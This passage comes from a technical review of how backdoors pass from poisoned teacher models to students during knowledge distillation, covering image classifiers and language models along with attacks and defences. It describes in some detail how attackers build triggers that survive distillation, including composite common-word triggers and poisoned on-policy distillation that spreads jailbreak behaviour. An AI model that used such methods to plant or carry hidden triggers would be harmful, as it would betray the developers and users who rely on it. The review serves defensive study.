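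ABD reduced the ASR for all three sources of images, though at very different costs in accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Distillation data | Attack | ASR without ABD | ASR with ABD | ACC without ABD | ACC with ABD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSKT | Trojan, watermark | 93.9 | 22.5 | 82.7 | 78.2 |
| ZSKT | BadNets, grid | 96.9 | 0.7 | 71.9 | 68.3 |
| CMI | Trojan, watermark | 99.0 | 8.0 | 89.1 | 79.8 |
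| CMI | BadNets, square | 95.9 | 6.0 | 88.3 | 83.2 |
| Patches | Trojan, watermark | 100 | 21.8 | 82.3 | 62.3 |
| Patches | BadNets, grid | 99.6 | 14.5 | 79.8 | 78.2 |

With ZSKT, ABD cut the average ASR across all ten attacks from 48.3% to 10.3%, but it also lowered average accuracy from 78.3% to 72.3%. Distillation on 10,000 clean images did better on both measures, with an ASR of 5.5% and an accuracy of 75.5%. ABD is useful to a defender who has no data, but it doesn't fully replace clean data.

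Its two parts, filtering and unlearning, fail in different cases. In a test without the check on shuffles, filtering alone cut the attack success rate of the BadNets grid trigger from 87.8% to 0.3%, while unlearning alone cut it only to 76.2%. For the watermark trigger, the rate was 57.0% with filtering alone, 44.1% with unlearning alone, and 22.5% with both. Hong and colleagues explain that unlearning misses a trigger if some other perturbation changes the student's outputs more.

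### A teacher built to mislead the generator

Ordinary poisoned teachers mislead the generator by accident. In *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group, studied teachers whose training makes this much more likely. An attacker with full control of training can use a method called non-transferable learning to push the network's responses to triggered images as far as possible from its responses to clean ones. The loss is

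$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \min\big(1,\;\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{feat}}\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{target}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{out}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{feat}}$ measure how much the outputs and internal features differ between the two kinds of image. The last term ties triggered images to the attacker's label, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are weights.

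This creates the kind of disagreement the generator is trained to find. Every training batch also mixes clean and triggered images, so the batch-normalisation loss pulls the generator towards producing the same mixture.

Across four triggers and three data-free methods, the students' average ASRs were between 71.3% and 100%. In four of the twelve cases, the student's accuracy was exactly 10%, which on CIFAR-10 suggests that it had failed as a classifier and gave every image the target label. The ASRs in those cases are misleading as a sign of a backdoor. The other eight students had accuracies between 46.0% and 72.3% and ASRs almost all near 100%, so they are better evidence that the backdoor passed from teacher to student.

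ABD failed against these teachers. Combined with CMI, it left attack success rates at 98.1% for Blend and 100% for SIG, while accuracy on Blend fell from 50.5% to 16.4%.

Hong, Chen and colleagues propose another way to sort the generated images. Their defence, adversarial trap escaping, applies a small adversarial perturbation to each image and checks whether its label changes. This kind of training places triggered images far from the boundaries between classes, so the perturbation rarely changes their labels, while it easily changes those of clean images. The student learns to match the teacher on images whose labels change and to differ from it on the rest.

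Learning only from the fragile images usually raised accuracy but left the ASR above 96% in eleven of the twelve cases, because some of those images could activate the backdoor. Training the student to differ from the teacher on the robust images reduced the ASR to between 2.2% and 68.5%. Accuracy was between 46.9% and 77.8%, compared with about 90% for the teachers. These results are better than ABD's, but the ASR was still above 30% in six cases.

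### Restricting the student's response to small patches

Yan and colleagues' defence, data-free holistic backdoor erasing (DHBE), lets the generator find the trigger but prevents the student from keeping the response. It adds a second generator, $G_p$, which produces small patches:

$$\max_{G,\,G_p}\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\|T(x)-S(x)\|_1 + \lambda\,\|S(x)-S(x+p)\|_1\Big], \quad x=G(z),\; p=G_p(z')$$

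Here $T$ and $S$ are logits, the bars denote the sum of absolute differences, and $z$ and $z'$ are random noise. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher. The second penalises the student if adding a patch $p$ at a random position changes its output. $G_p$ trains to find the patches that the student is most sensitive to, so it should find the trigger if the student still responds to the trigger.

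The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so only the patch term trains it to drop the backdoor. The first term repairs any damage to its performance on the ordinary task.

The DHBE paper tested its method on nine ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using three patch sizes for each of the BadNets, CL and Trojan attacks. The other methods received 2,000 clean images, while DHBE received none. All figures are averages in percent.

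| Method | ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 87.31 | 94.95 |
| Fine-tuning | 14.31 | 90.57 |
| Attention distillation | 3.60 | 90.62 |
| DHBE | 1.59 | 94.27 |

DHBE lowered accuracy by only 0.68 points, far less than ABD did. The comparison isn't entirely fair to ABD, because its student is a smaller network trained from scratch, whereas DHBE repairs a network already trained on the task. DHBE also worked on datasets with more classes and on faces, with ASRs of at most 6.49%, although accuracy on one ImageNet subset fell by up to 4.2 points.

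Yan and colleagues then stamped the same trigger on each image several times. After attention distillation, the average ASR of the three BadNets networks rose from 3.57% with one trigger to 40.11% with four and 62.24% with nine. After DHBE, it rose from 0.05% to 0.28% and 1.20%. A network with a low ASR for a single trigger can therefore still contain a weakened backdoor that an attacker can use, and DHBE seems to remove more of the response to the trigger than attention distillation does.

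DHBE's main limitation is that it assumes triggers are small. Yan and colleagues measure a trigger's size by adding up its changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare the total with the estimated distance between classes. A 5×5 patch across three colour channels changes an image by at most 75, while the distance between CIFAR-10's cats and dogs is about 283. But a Blend pattern at only 10% opacity could change an image by up to 307. If the student had to ignore every change of that size, it might also stop telling cats from dogs. DHBE's generator produces only small patches, and all nine backdoors used square patches, so the results provide little evidence about Blend, SIG or WaNet. Pang and colleagues also had trouble with these three attacks when they used unrelated photographs.

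Another option is to avoid distillation and its inputs. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) introduced OTBR, which merges a network with a pruned version of itself. In the original experiments, OTBR succeeded against all seven attacks on three datasets, but in Lee and colleagues' ImageNet tests it left BadNets and Blend almost intact.

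## Which representations carry the backdoor from teacher to student?

Students trained on the same images can copy different things from a poisoned teacher: its most likely label, its full probabilities, its attention maps or the raw activations of its channels. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher also has the teacher's weights. If the backdoor were confined to one of these, a defender could avoid the backdoor by copying something else.

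### Attention maps and raw activations

Li and colleagues argue that attention maps have two advantages over raw activations besides giving backdoor neurons a gradient. A trigger may weakly activate many channels, and summing across channels combines these responses into one strong signal. Maps are also much smaller, which should make them easier to match. In the last group of layers in WRN-16-1, a map has 64 values, compared with 4,096 for the raw activations.

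The usual distance between raw activations also sums over channels, which weakens the argument about scattered responses. Suppose a trigger excites 64 channels by 0.5 each in the student and none of them in the teacher. At that position, the squared distance between the raw activations is 64 × 0.25 = 16, and the two attention maps also differ by 16.

The gradient argument favours matching attention maps over raw activations, but only for backdoor neurons that clean images activate at least weakly. Suppose that at one position the student has activations of 4 and 0.3 in two channels, while the teacher has 2 and 0.3. Matching raw activations lowers only the first channel, because the second already matches the teacher's. Matching maps lowers both (ignoring normalisation), because the student's total is too high and each channel's gradient depends on its own activation. If the second channel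 belongs to the backdoor, only map matching weakens it.

Li and colleagues' experiment on BadNets fits this account. Both kinds of matching gave students with about 82% accuracy, but matching raw activations left an ASR of 98.44%, compared with 17.18% after fine-tuning with no alignment. Raw matching therefore seems to have protected the backdoor from the simultaneous fine-tuning.

The comparison covers only one attack on one small network, and the weight given to the raw activations in the loss isn't reported. The mechanism is also an inference, because Li and colleagues didn't measure the gradients that backdoor neurons receive during training. They only show how 64 channels respond to a single triggered image.

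Matching raw activations may be a problem mainly when the student starts from the poisoned weights. In Han and colleagues' experiments with encoders, raw features worked almost as well as attention maps when the student started with a warm-up instead. Those students' starting weights contained no backdoor that raw matching could preserve.

Li and colleagues also compared four ways of turning activations into a map, again on BadNets. All figures are percentages.

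| How the map combines channels | ASR after epoch 1 | ASR after epoch 5 | ACC after epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of absolute values | 11.81 | 12.28 | 81.50 |
| Sum of absolute values | 9.38 | 6.89 | 81.46 |
| Mean of squares | 1.98 | 4.60 | 81.30 |
| Sum of squares | 1.36 | 4.21 | 81.55 |

They chose the sum of squares because it had the best overall results. But a mean is the sum divided by the number of channels, and that constant cancels out when the loss divides each map by its own norm, so the mean and the sum should give the same training signal. The 5.4-point gap between the first two rows must therefore come from chance or from some detail of the code, and it is about as large as the average gap between absolute values and squares. Squaring may still help, since both squared versions ended below both unsquared ones, but two runs of each are weak evidence.

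### Re-drawing weights at different depths

Pang and colleagues looked for the backdoor in the weights of ResNet-18, whose eight blocks form four stages. They replaced about a fifth of the weights in one stage at a time with random values, then used t-SNE, which places images with similar features close together, to plot how the network represented clean and triggered images.

With BadNets, re-drawing either of the first two stages scrambled the clean classes but left the link between the trigger and the target label intact. Re-drawing either of the last two kept the classes recognisable and partly broke the link. The early stages are clearly fragile, because re-drawing a fifth of the weights changes only about 29,000 in the first stage, compared with 1.7 million in the last.

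For Blend, by contrast, they concluded from their plots that re-drawing either of the first two stages broke the link, although it also destroyed the clean classes. Blend's pattern covers the whole image, so it may depend on early layers in a way that a small corner patch doesn't. Because t-SNE distorts the distances between clusters, it is also easy to read too much into these plots.

The results after distillation are more informative. Pang and colleagues compared three ways of distributing the new values, each replacing about a fifth of all the weights. The figures are percentages averaged over six attacks on CIFAR-10.

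| Share of weights re-drawn | ASR | ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with depth | 3.74 | 91.59 |
| Same at every depth | 3.87 | 91.39 |
| Falls with depth | 2.11 | 86.30 |

Concentrating the new values in deep layers gave almost the same results as spreading them evenly, and spreading them evenly gave a lower ASR on four of the six attacks. This is surprising because, in the BadNets plots, spreading them evenly had mixed the clean classes together before distillation. Distillation evidently repaired most of that damage.

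Putting more of the new values in early layers removed the backdoors most thoroughly. WaNet's ASR, for instance, was 2.17% instead of 9.86%. But it also lowered average accuracy by more than five points, because the student lost basic visual features that it couldn't fully relearn from the teacher's outputs.

These results are hard to reconcile with a backdoor that sits only in the deep layers. A trigger's signal has to pass through the whole network to reach the output, so damage at any depth may block it. The neurons Gu and colleagues found in the last convolutional layer that respond only to the trigger could be the end of that path.

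### Soft and hard labels

Pang and colleagues normally train the student to match the teacher's probabilities, or soft labels. They also tried hard labels, which contain only the teacher's most likely class. On clean CIFAR-10 images, this reduced the average ASR from 3.74% to 2.77% and accuracy from 91.59% to 90.50%.

WaNet accounts for the whole improvement, because its ASR fell from 9.86% with soft labels to 3.16% with hard ones. Across the other five attacks, the average ASR was 2.5% with soft labels and 2.7% with hard ones. So for most of these backdoors, the teacher's probabilities on clean images transferred no more of the backdoor than its top label alone did.

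Pang and colleagues note that most of the teacher's hard labels match the true labels because the teacher is so accurate on these images. Distillation on hard labels is therefore close to ordinary fine-tuning, except that the student starts with a fifth of its weights randomly reinitialized. Yet ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of images left the CL backdoor almost intact, while hard-label distillation cut its ASR to 1.86%. The starting weights probably explain this gap, since the labels are nearly the same, though the learning rates may also have differed.

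The probabilities seem to matter much more for Wang and Zhao's attack, because the attack success rate in their student models rose steeply with the distillation temperature. The way the attacker plants the backdoor may explain the difference. Wang and Zhao used very small training steps, whereas Pang and colleagues trained most of their poisoned teachers on the backdoor and the ordinary task together, with an initial learning rate of 0.1.

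### Attacks on feature distillation

Matching activations gives an attacker another way to pass a backdoor to the student. In *CheatKD*, Jinyin Chen, Xiao Li and colleagues (2024) designed a backdoor for students that copy a teacher's internal features. The attacker picks some neurons in a layer that the student is likely to copy. Starting with a random trigger, the attacker repeatedly adjusts it to drive these neurons towards a fixed value, and trains the teacher to carry the backdoor. The attack had an average success rate of 85.7% across four datasets and six pairs of networks.

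*Like Teacher, Like Pupil* (2024), by the same lead author, takes a similar approach. Chen, Li and colleagues describe it as encoding the backdoor in the activations of specific layers.

These attacks challenge the idea that clean images filter out a backdoor regardless of what the student copies. The attacks may work because the chosen neurons also respond to ordinary images. A student that learns to reproduce those responses may develop similar neurons, which the trigger can then activate. Alternatively, the trigger might fool even networks that have no backdoor. Wang and Zhao raise this objection to other attacks with optimised triggers.

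Some backdoors pass through features more readily than others. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested three attacks on ordinary feature distillation in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*. On CIFAR-100, the students' ASR was 94% to 96% for CheatKD. It was 74% to 77% for the latent backdoor attack, which ties the trigger to features in the middle of the network, and 21% to 24% for the hidden trigger attack, which moves the features of poisoned images towards those of the target class. The comparison doesn't include the hidden trigger's ASR in the teacher, so that backdoor may have been weak there too.

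### Cleaning the features before copying them

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also developed a defence, RobustKD, which alters the teacher's features before the student copies them. It relies on their observation that activations vary more in backdoored networks than in clean ones, typically by at least 30%. They suggest that a backdoored network's response is concentrated on one part of the image, while a clean network's is more spread out. For example, four activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8 have a variance of 12, while activations of 1, 2, 2 and 3 have the same mean but a variance of 0.5.

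For each layer that the student will copy, the defender adds a correction to the teacher's features $F$:

$$F' = F + m\,p$$

Here $p$ is a correction of the same size as the features and $m$ is a number that scales it. The defender adjusts the correction to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \mathrm{Var}(F'),$$

where the first term keeps the teacher's final layer accurate on clean images and the second makes the features more even. The student then learns to match $F'$ instead of $F$.

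The table gives averages over 12 combinations of datasets and networks, in percentages.

| Attack | ASR, ordinary feature distillation | ASR, RobustKD | ACC, ordinary feature distillation | ACC, RobustKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheatKD | 84.6 | 6.8 | 89.8 | 87.0 |
| Latent backdoor | 71.3 | 4.7 | 89.5 | 87.3 |

ASR falls sharply, but some of the accuracy figures look doubtful. On traffic signs, six of the eight students trained by ordinary distillation scored exactly 100%, while their teachers scored between 98.57% and 99.27%.

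RobustKD gives the most direct evidence about which layers pass the backdoor on. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues cleaned only the last of the copied layers, one student still had an ASR of about 69%, and the lowest ASR was around 20%. Cleaning the last two layers still left an ASR of at least 40% in one CheatKD test, and cleaning all the copied layers worked best. A student can therefore learn the backdoor from intermediate layers even when the features just before the classifier are clean.

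Students kept more of the backdoor when their architecture was closer to the teacher's. With a WRN-28-4 teacher poisoned by CheatKD, RobustKD left an attack success rate of 13.32% in a student of the same width and 10.94% in one of the same depth. The rate was 4.32% in a student that differed in both and 3.31% in a ResNet-56.

It is less clear that variance identifies the backdoor. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues dropped the variance term and adjusted the features only to keep the teacher accurate, the defence still worked well, with an ASR of 2% in the best case. Using only the variance term removed more of the backdoor overall but usually lowered accuracy by about six points.

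In another test, the attacker trained the teacher to keep its variance low. The students' ASR rose to between 12.86% and 19.43%, compared with 3.31% to 13.32% for the same pairs of networks under the original attack. If the defence depended entirely on variance, the ASR should have risen more. It may have stayed low partly because correct labels shape the corrected features.

RobustKD's published procedure chooses $m$ by measuring the student's ASR, which a defender without the trigger can't do. Attention distillation has the same practical problem. The choice of $m$ may not matter much, though, because in a test of several values, RobustKD removed at least 70% of the backdoor even with a poor one.

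### The same teacher copied in different ways

Chen, Li and colleagues came closest to comparing these routes directly when they distilled their SCAR teachers through outputs, features and relations between samples. The table gives the percentage ASR for each, averaged over three student architectures. The last two columns are for weaker versions of the attack, one without the simulated student and one with a plain white patch as the trigger.

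| What the student copies | SCAR, CIFAR-10 | SCAR, ImageNet subset | No simulated student, CIFAR-10 | White patch, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 95.1 | 69.4 | 55.3 | 1.4 |
| Features | 91.8 | 61.6 | 44.0 | 1.4 |
| Relations | 96.2 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 1.4 |

The choice of trigger affected the attack's success far more than what the student copied from the teacher. The full attack succeeded whether the student copied outputs, features or relations, even though the simulated student had copied only outputs. The white patch failed in all three cases. What the student copied made the most difference when the attack was run without the simulated student. In that setting, the attack success rate in EfficientViT, the student least like the teacher, was 5.29% when it copied features and 54.19% when it copied relations.

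The experiment can't show how much of the backdoor each route carries. All the students also trained on correct labels. The feature method, from *Knowledge Distillation with the Reused Teacher Classifier*, gives the student the teacher's final layer as well as its features, as the title suggests. Most importantly, if SCAR's trigger fools most networks anyway, it would succeed by every route even if the teacher passed nothing on.

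The best-supported conclusion is that inherited weights can preserve a backdoor when training on clean images doesn't disturb them. A student with new weights can acquire the backdoor only if it has changed how the teacher responds to the distillation images. That change could appear in the teacher's outputs, its intermediate features or both, probably depending on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

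To test which representations carry the backdoor, researchers would need to distill one poisoned teacher into several students using the same clean images. The students should have the same architecture and random starting weights, and each should copy only one of hard labels, probabilities, attention maps or raw activations. Students that copy only attention maps or activations would also need a classifier, which researchers could train afterwards in the same way for each. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) uses a similar design for language models, distilling one modified teacher both as text and as logits.

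A matching set of students should learn from a clean teacher, to measure how well the trigger works without a backdoor. Wang and Zhao call a trigger weak if adding it raises a clean network's share of target-class predictions by no more than a small margin, such as ten percentage points.

The teachers should include one with an ordinary BadNets backdoor, one with Wang and Zhao's, and one with CheatKD's. If Wang and Zhao's backdoor passed through probabilities but not hard labels, the teacher's scores for unlikely classes would have to carry it. If CheatKD's passed through raw activations but not attention maps, the pattern across individual channels would carry it, and a defender could avoid the backdoor by copying only the maps.

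## Does distilling a poisoned language model give a clean student?

Distilling a language model on clean prompts removes most ordinary backdoors, much as it does for image classifiers. But clean prompts are harder to identify than clean images, because a trigger can be a combination of everyday words that each appear in thousands of harmless prompts.

Developers can also choose among sequence, logit and on-policy distillation, which differ in where the training text comes from and whether the student learns from the teacher's probabilities.

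The attacker usually targets a behaviour rather than a label, such as answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones or replying in French. ASR is how often this behaviour appears with the trigger, and FTR is how often it appears without it.

### Rare triggers on clean prompts

*Pay Attention to the Triggers*, by De Muri, Vero and colleagues, tested six existing backdoors in Llama 2 models. Each poisoned model was meant to answer harmful requests when its trigger was present. The students began as clean copies of Llama 2 Chat 7B and learned to match a teacher's logits on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 general instructions. A separate language model then judged the answers to 300 harmful requests.

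| Backdoor | Trigger | Teacher ASR | Teacher FTR | Student ASR | Student FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A rare word | 23.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| MTBA | Any one of several strings | 10.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| CTBA | Several strings together | 36.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Sleeper | A phrase stating the year | 21.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| VPI | A mention of a chosen topic | 19.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
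| RLHF-p | A word at the end of the prompt | 93.3 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

No student's ASR reached 6%. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, so the most informative result is the last row, where the ASR fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student. The trigger words occur in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, so the students were trained on almost no examples of how the teachers responded to them.

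### Why part of a trigger leaves a trace

De Muri and colleagues then built a backdoor to survive distillation. Its trigger is a set of words that are individually common but rarely occur together. In the version for Alpaca, each of the three trigger words appears in thousands of instructions, but only 128 instructions contain all three.

The teacher rarely misbehaves when a prompt contains only one of the trigger words, but its output probabilities still shift slightly. Suppose the backdoor makes it reply in French. Without any trigger words, the odds that its reply starts in French might be 1 to 10,000. If one trigger word multiplies those odds by fifty, they become 1 to 200, and someone reading the replies would hardly notice the change.

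A student that matches the teacher's probabilities is trained on the raised probability every time the word occurs. If it learns that each of the three words multiplies the odds by fifty, all three together multiply them by 125,000. The odds of a French reply are then 12.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%, even if the student has never been trained on the three words together. Real models may not combine the effects exactly this way, but effects that add in the logits multiply the odds.

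To test this account, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca instruction that contained a trigger word and then gradually put them back. The student's ASR rose as the share of these instructions grew. Most of the rise came from instructions with exactly one trigger word, probably because they are much more common. The 128 instructions with the full trigger therefore can't explain most of the transfer.

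The paper's headline figure of about 60% comes from a favorable case for the attacker. In the basic jailbreak test, where the attacker correctly guessed that the victim would use Alpaca, the ASR was 99.0% in the Llama 3.1 8B teacher and 23.9% in its Llama 3.2 3B student. The student's ASR reached 59.9% when the attacker prepared for three possible datasets and the victim used ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. A backdoor that made the model reply in French transferred more easily, with an ASR of 62.8% on Alpaca and an FTR of 1.9%.

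Some high ASRs in other model families don't show a backdoor. A Qwen2.5 student answered 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger, but also 45.3% without it. Much of the first figure therefore reflects a general loss of safety training. A Mistral student taught by a Llama 2 teacher answered 20.7% with the trigger and 21.1% without it. The French backdoor did pass from Llama 2 to Mistral, with an ASR of 68.6% and an FTR of 3.3%, so a backdoor can pass between models from different developers.

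The student's training settings also affect how much of the backdoor it picks up. Raising its learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 increased the jailbreak ASR on Alpaca from 23.9% to 59.6%, but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 60% to 51%. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, one setting gave an ASR of 48.2% and an MMLU score of 58%. Training the student harder to match the teacher may therefore transfer more of the backdoor.

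### Text compared with probabilities

In the French example, a student that saw only text would see a French opening in about one in 200 replies to prompts with one trigger word. Text should therefore carry much less of the backdoor than probabilities do. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues compared distillation from text with distillation from probabilities, using teachers that refuse harmless instructions when a trigger is present.

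Each student trained on either 3,000 of the teacher's answers to questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, or 3,000 number sequences that the teacher had continued. With each dataset, one student learned from the text alone and another from the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at each position. The researchers tried four triggers. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that a Gemma-4B student refused after learning from a teacher of the same size.

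| Trigger | Dolly, text | Numbers, text | Dolly, logits | Numbers, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare made-up word | 2.5 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 10.5 |
| Three common words | 1.5 | 2.0 | 85.5 | 2.0 |
| First five-digit number | 2.0 | 5.5 | 44.0 | 35.0 |
| Second five-digit number | 2.5 | 1.5 | 46.0 | 16.0 |

Across the four students and all triggers, the average refusal rate was 1.7% after training on text and 20.5% after training on logits. Models that had not gone through distillation refused 2.2% of the same prompts.

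Mansurov and colleagues conclude that whether a teacher's hidden property passes to the student depends on the property's structure, not on the data the student sees. They base this on a comparison with knowledge of exam questions, which did pass through text. When the smallest Qwen student trained on number sequences from a teacher that had studied ARC-Challenge, a science exam, its score on the exam rose from 50.0% to 56.3%. When the teacher hadn't studied the exam, the student's score fell to 47.4%.

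The exam results support the first half of their conclusion. Knowledge of an exam may slightly alter a model's output on all inputs, whereas a backdoor has most of its effect when the trigger is present. But the trigger results contradict the second half. The same common-word backdoor reached 85.5% with Dolly's questions and 2.0% with number sequences. On number sequences, the two numerical triggers did better than the common words. The data therefore matters a great deal, in the way that De Muri and colleagues' account predicts.

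The results are less consistent in the other model family. The larger Qwen student refused 69.0% of prompts with the common-word trigger after logit distillation on Dolly and 9.0% after the same distillation on numbers. But after distillation on numbers, one numerical trigger caused slightly fewer refusals than the common words, at 7.0%, and the other caused more, at 15.0%. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

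The 41.5% for a rare made-up word is harder to explain, because De Muri and colleagues used the same word in their BadNets test and found an ASR of 0.7% in the student. The behaviour and how it was measured may explain some of the difference. No student in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments repeated the teacher's refusal sentence word for word. A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and many of the refusals were statements that the student didn't understand the question. These were especially frequent with the three common words, which make a prompt ungrammatical when inserted at random.

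The undistilled models answered the same prompts, so distillation changed the students. But nobody tested these students with other inserted words. They may have learned to respond to the trigger or become more likely to refuse any strange prompt.

Training on text may still have transferred some of the backdoor. On triggered prompts, the Gemma-4B model's typical probability for each token of the refusal sentence was about 4% before distillation, 25% after training on Dolly text and 56% after training on Dolly logits. The student trained on text still didn't refuse. The paper doesn't give the students' figures for clean prompts, so the increase may be unrelated to the trigger.

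### Backdoors in number sequences

Three thousand examples are also a small test of what a teacher's text can pass to a student. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can come to prefer owls by training on number sequences from a teacher that prefers owls. The numbers have no meaningful connection to owls, and the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share the same base model.

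Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, asked whether a backdoor could pass through numbers in the same way. They trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 number sequences, which contained no names and no French. They answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. On prompts with men's names or no names, the rate was zero.

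The backdoor also passed through text alone, but only with far more data. A student trained on 4.5 million number sequences from a different teacher answered in French on up to 17.0% of prompts with women's names. It first did so after about 3.4 million examples, more than a thousand times as many as Mansurov and colleagues used. Their near-zero results for text may therefore be due to too little data rather than a limit on what text can transmit.

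It isn't clear how often this would happen in practice. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, and Dubiński and colleagues found that backdoor transfer depended strongly on their LoRA settings. Backdoors don't always need a shared base model to transfer, since De Muri and colleagues' French backdoor passed from Llama to Mistral.

### On-policy distillation with a few triggered prompts

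An attacker who can place a few triggered prompts in the distillation data doesn't need common words or millions of examples. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who supplies a poisoned teacher and some triggered prompts, but no harmful answers. The student writes its own answers in on-policy distillation, so it might seem to have no harmful text to learn from.

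The teacher's probabilities are enough to transfer the backdoor to the student. Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.95 to "I" as the first word of a refusal. The poisoned teacher gives that word 0.97 on a clean prompt, but only 0.05 on a triggered prompt, because it would answer the request. The logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's is about 0.02 in the first case and −2.9 in the second. Training therefore barely changes the refusal on the clean prompt but strongly discourages it on the triggered one.

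Fu and colleagues compared four methods with Llama 3.2 3B as both teacher and student. The trigger appeared in 2% of roughly 10,000 prompts. All four methods used the same number of training steps and the same learning rate. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Who wrote the training text | What the student matches | ASR | FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities, reverse KL | 89.2 | 15.8 |
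| Sequence distillation | Teacher | Text only | 56.7 | 6.7 |
| Logit distillation | Teacher | Probabilities, forward KL | 61.7 | 8.3 |
| Offline reverse KL | Teacher | Probabilities, reverse KL | 53.3 | 16.7 |

The 56.7% ASR for sequence distillation is far higher than Mansurov and colleagues found for text, but here the training text includes the teacher's harmful answers to about 200 triggered prompts. Adding the teacher's probabilities raised the ASR by only five points. Whether the student sees text or probabilities matters much less once the data contains triggered prompts.

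On-policy distillation and the last method in the table minimise the same divergence, but their ASRs differ by 36 points. The main difference is that the student writes the training text in on-policy distillation, while the teacher writes it in the other method. On-policy training may work better for the attacker because it corrects the student's own refusals, whereas the teacher's harmful answers contain no refusals to correct. The size of the gap is uncertain because the on-policy ASR has a reported spread of 8.8 points and its FTR a spread of 13.8.

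A student might also write a harmful answer by chance, which the teacher might then reinforce. To rule this out, Fu and colleagues removed harmful answers before the teacher scored them. The backdoor still spread, and the ASR rose with the share of triggered prompts much as it had before. With triggers in only 0.5% of the prompts and no filtering, the ASR ranged from 31.7% to 71.7% across four pairs of models.

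The number of passes through the data matters too. In an earlier experiment from *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) added ten triggered prompts to 1,000 clean ones. A Qwen2.5 3B student with a teacher of the same size had an attack success rate (ASR) near zero after eight epochs but about 67% after sixteen. Smaller students needed more triggered prompts to learn the backdoor, and at 1% their ASR stayed near zero for all sixteen epochs.

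Meanwhile, the students became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. Luo and colleagues also tried limiting the size of the teacher's corrections, which delayed the backdoor in some settings but didn't reliably prevent it.

Both on-policy studies combined a poisoned teacher with triggered prompts. Their results aren't evidence that backdoors arise by themselves when the teacher and prompts are clean, a point Song and Zheng make about Luo and colleagues' attack. The results also don't show what on-policy distillation would do with a poisoned teacher, clean prompts and a trigger made of common words.

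### Removing or reversing the teacher's signal

To check that the teacher's probabilities carry the backdoor, Fu and colleagues changed them directly. They paired each triggered prompt with a clean one that had the same meaning. If $\ell_T$ and $\ell_C$ are the teacher's log-probabilities for the two prompts, they can be split into a shared part and a difference:

$$M = \frac{\ell_C + \ell_T}{2}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\ell_C - \ell_T}{2}$$

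The original values are then $\ell_C = M + \Delta$ and $\ell_T = M - \Delta$.

In the "removed" version, the student receives only $M$ for both prompts, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The "misdirected" version keeps the difference but reverses its direction in half of the pairs.

For example, a teacher with only two possible first words might give "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1 on the clean prompt, and the reverse on the triggered prompt. Removing this difference gives each word a probability of 0.5 on both prompts. Misdirecting the difference leaves half of the pairs unchanged, and in the other half the student learns to say "Sure" on the clean prompt and "Sorry" on the triggered one.

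Removing the difference almost eliminated the gap between the students' ASR and FTR. Misdirecting the difference also narrowed the gap, and in some settings reversed it. The first result is close to inevitable, since a student can't learn to distinguish two prompts if its teacher treats them identically. But it does show that neither the triggered prompts alone nor weights that the student shares with the teacher were enough to create the backdoor. Removing the difference takes away the backdoor signal, but it also makes what the student learns on the paired clean prompts less safe. In the example, "Sorry" fell from 0.9 to 0.5 on those prompts.

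Fu and colleagues turned the idea into a defence called Difference Gated Distillation. For every prompt, the defender makes a second version in which synonyms replace uncommon words. The student answers the original prompt, and the teacher gives probabilities for that answer under both versions, $q$ and $q^R$. The defender measures the gap between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^R\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(q + q^R)$$

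The student learns from the rewritten prompt's probabilities at tokens where $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and from the original prompt's probabilities elsewhere. Even small changes in probability can exceed the recommended threshold of 0.0025. With only two possible words, for example, changing one word's probability from 0.90 to 0.85 is enough.

At that threshold the ASR fell from 89.2% to 15.0% and the FTR from 15.8% to 5.0%. The best of four existing defences, which deletes words that look out of place, left an ASR of 30.8% and an FTR of 21.7%. Results for different thresholds show that the defence also reduces general ability somewhat.

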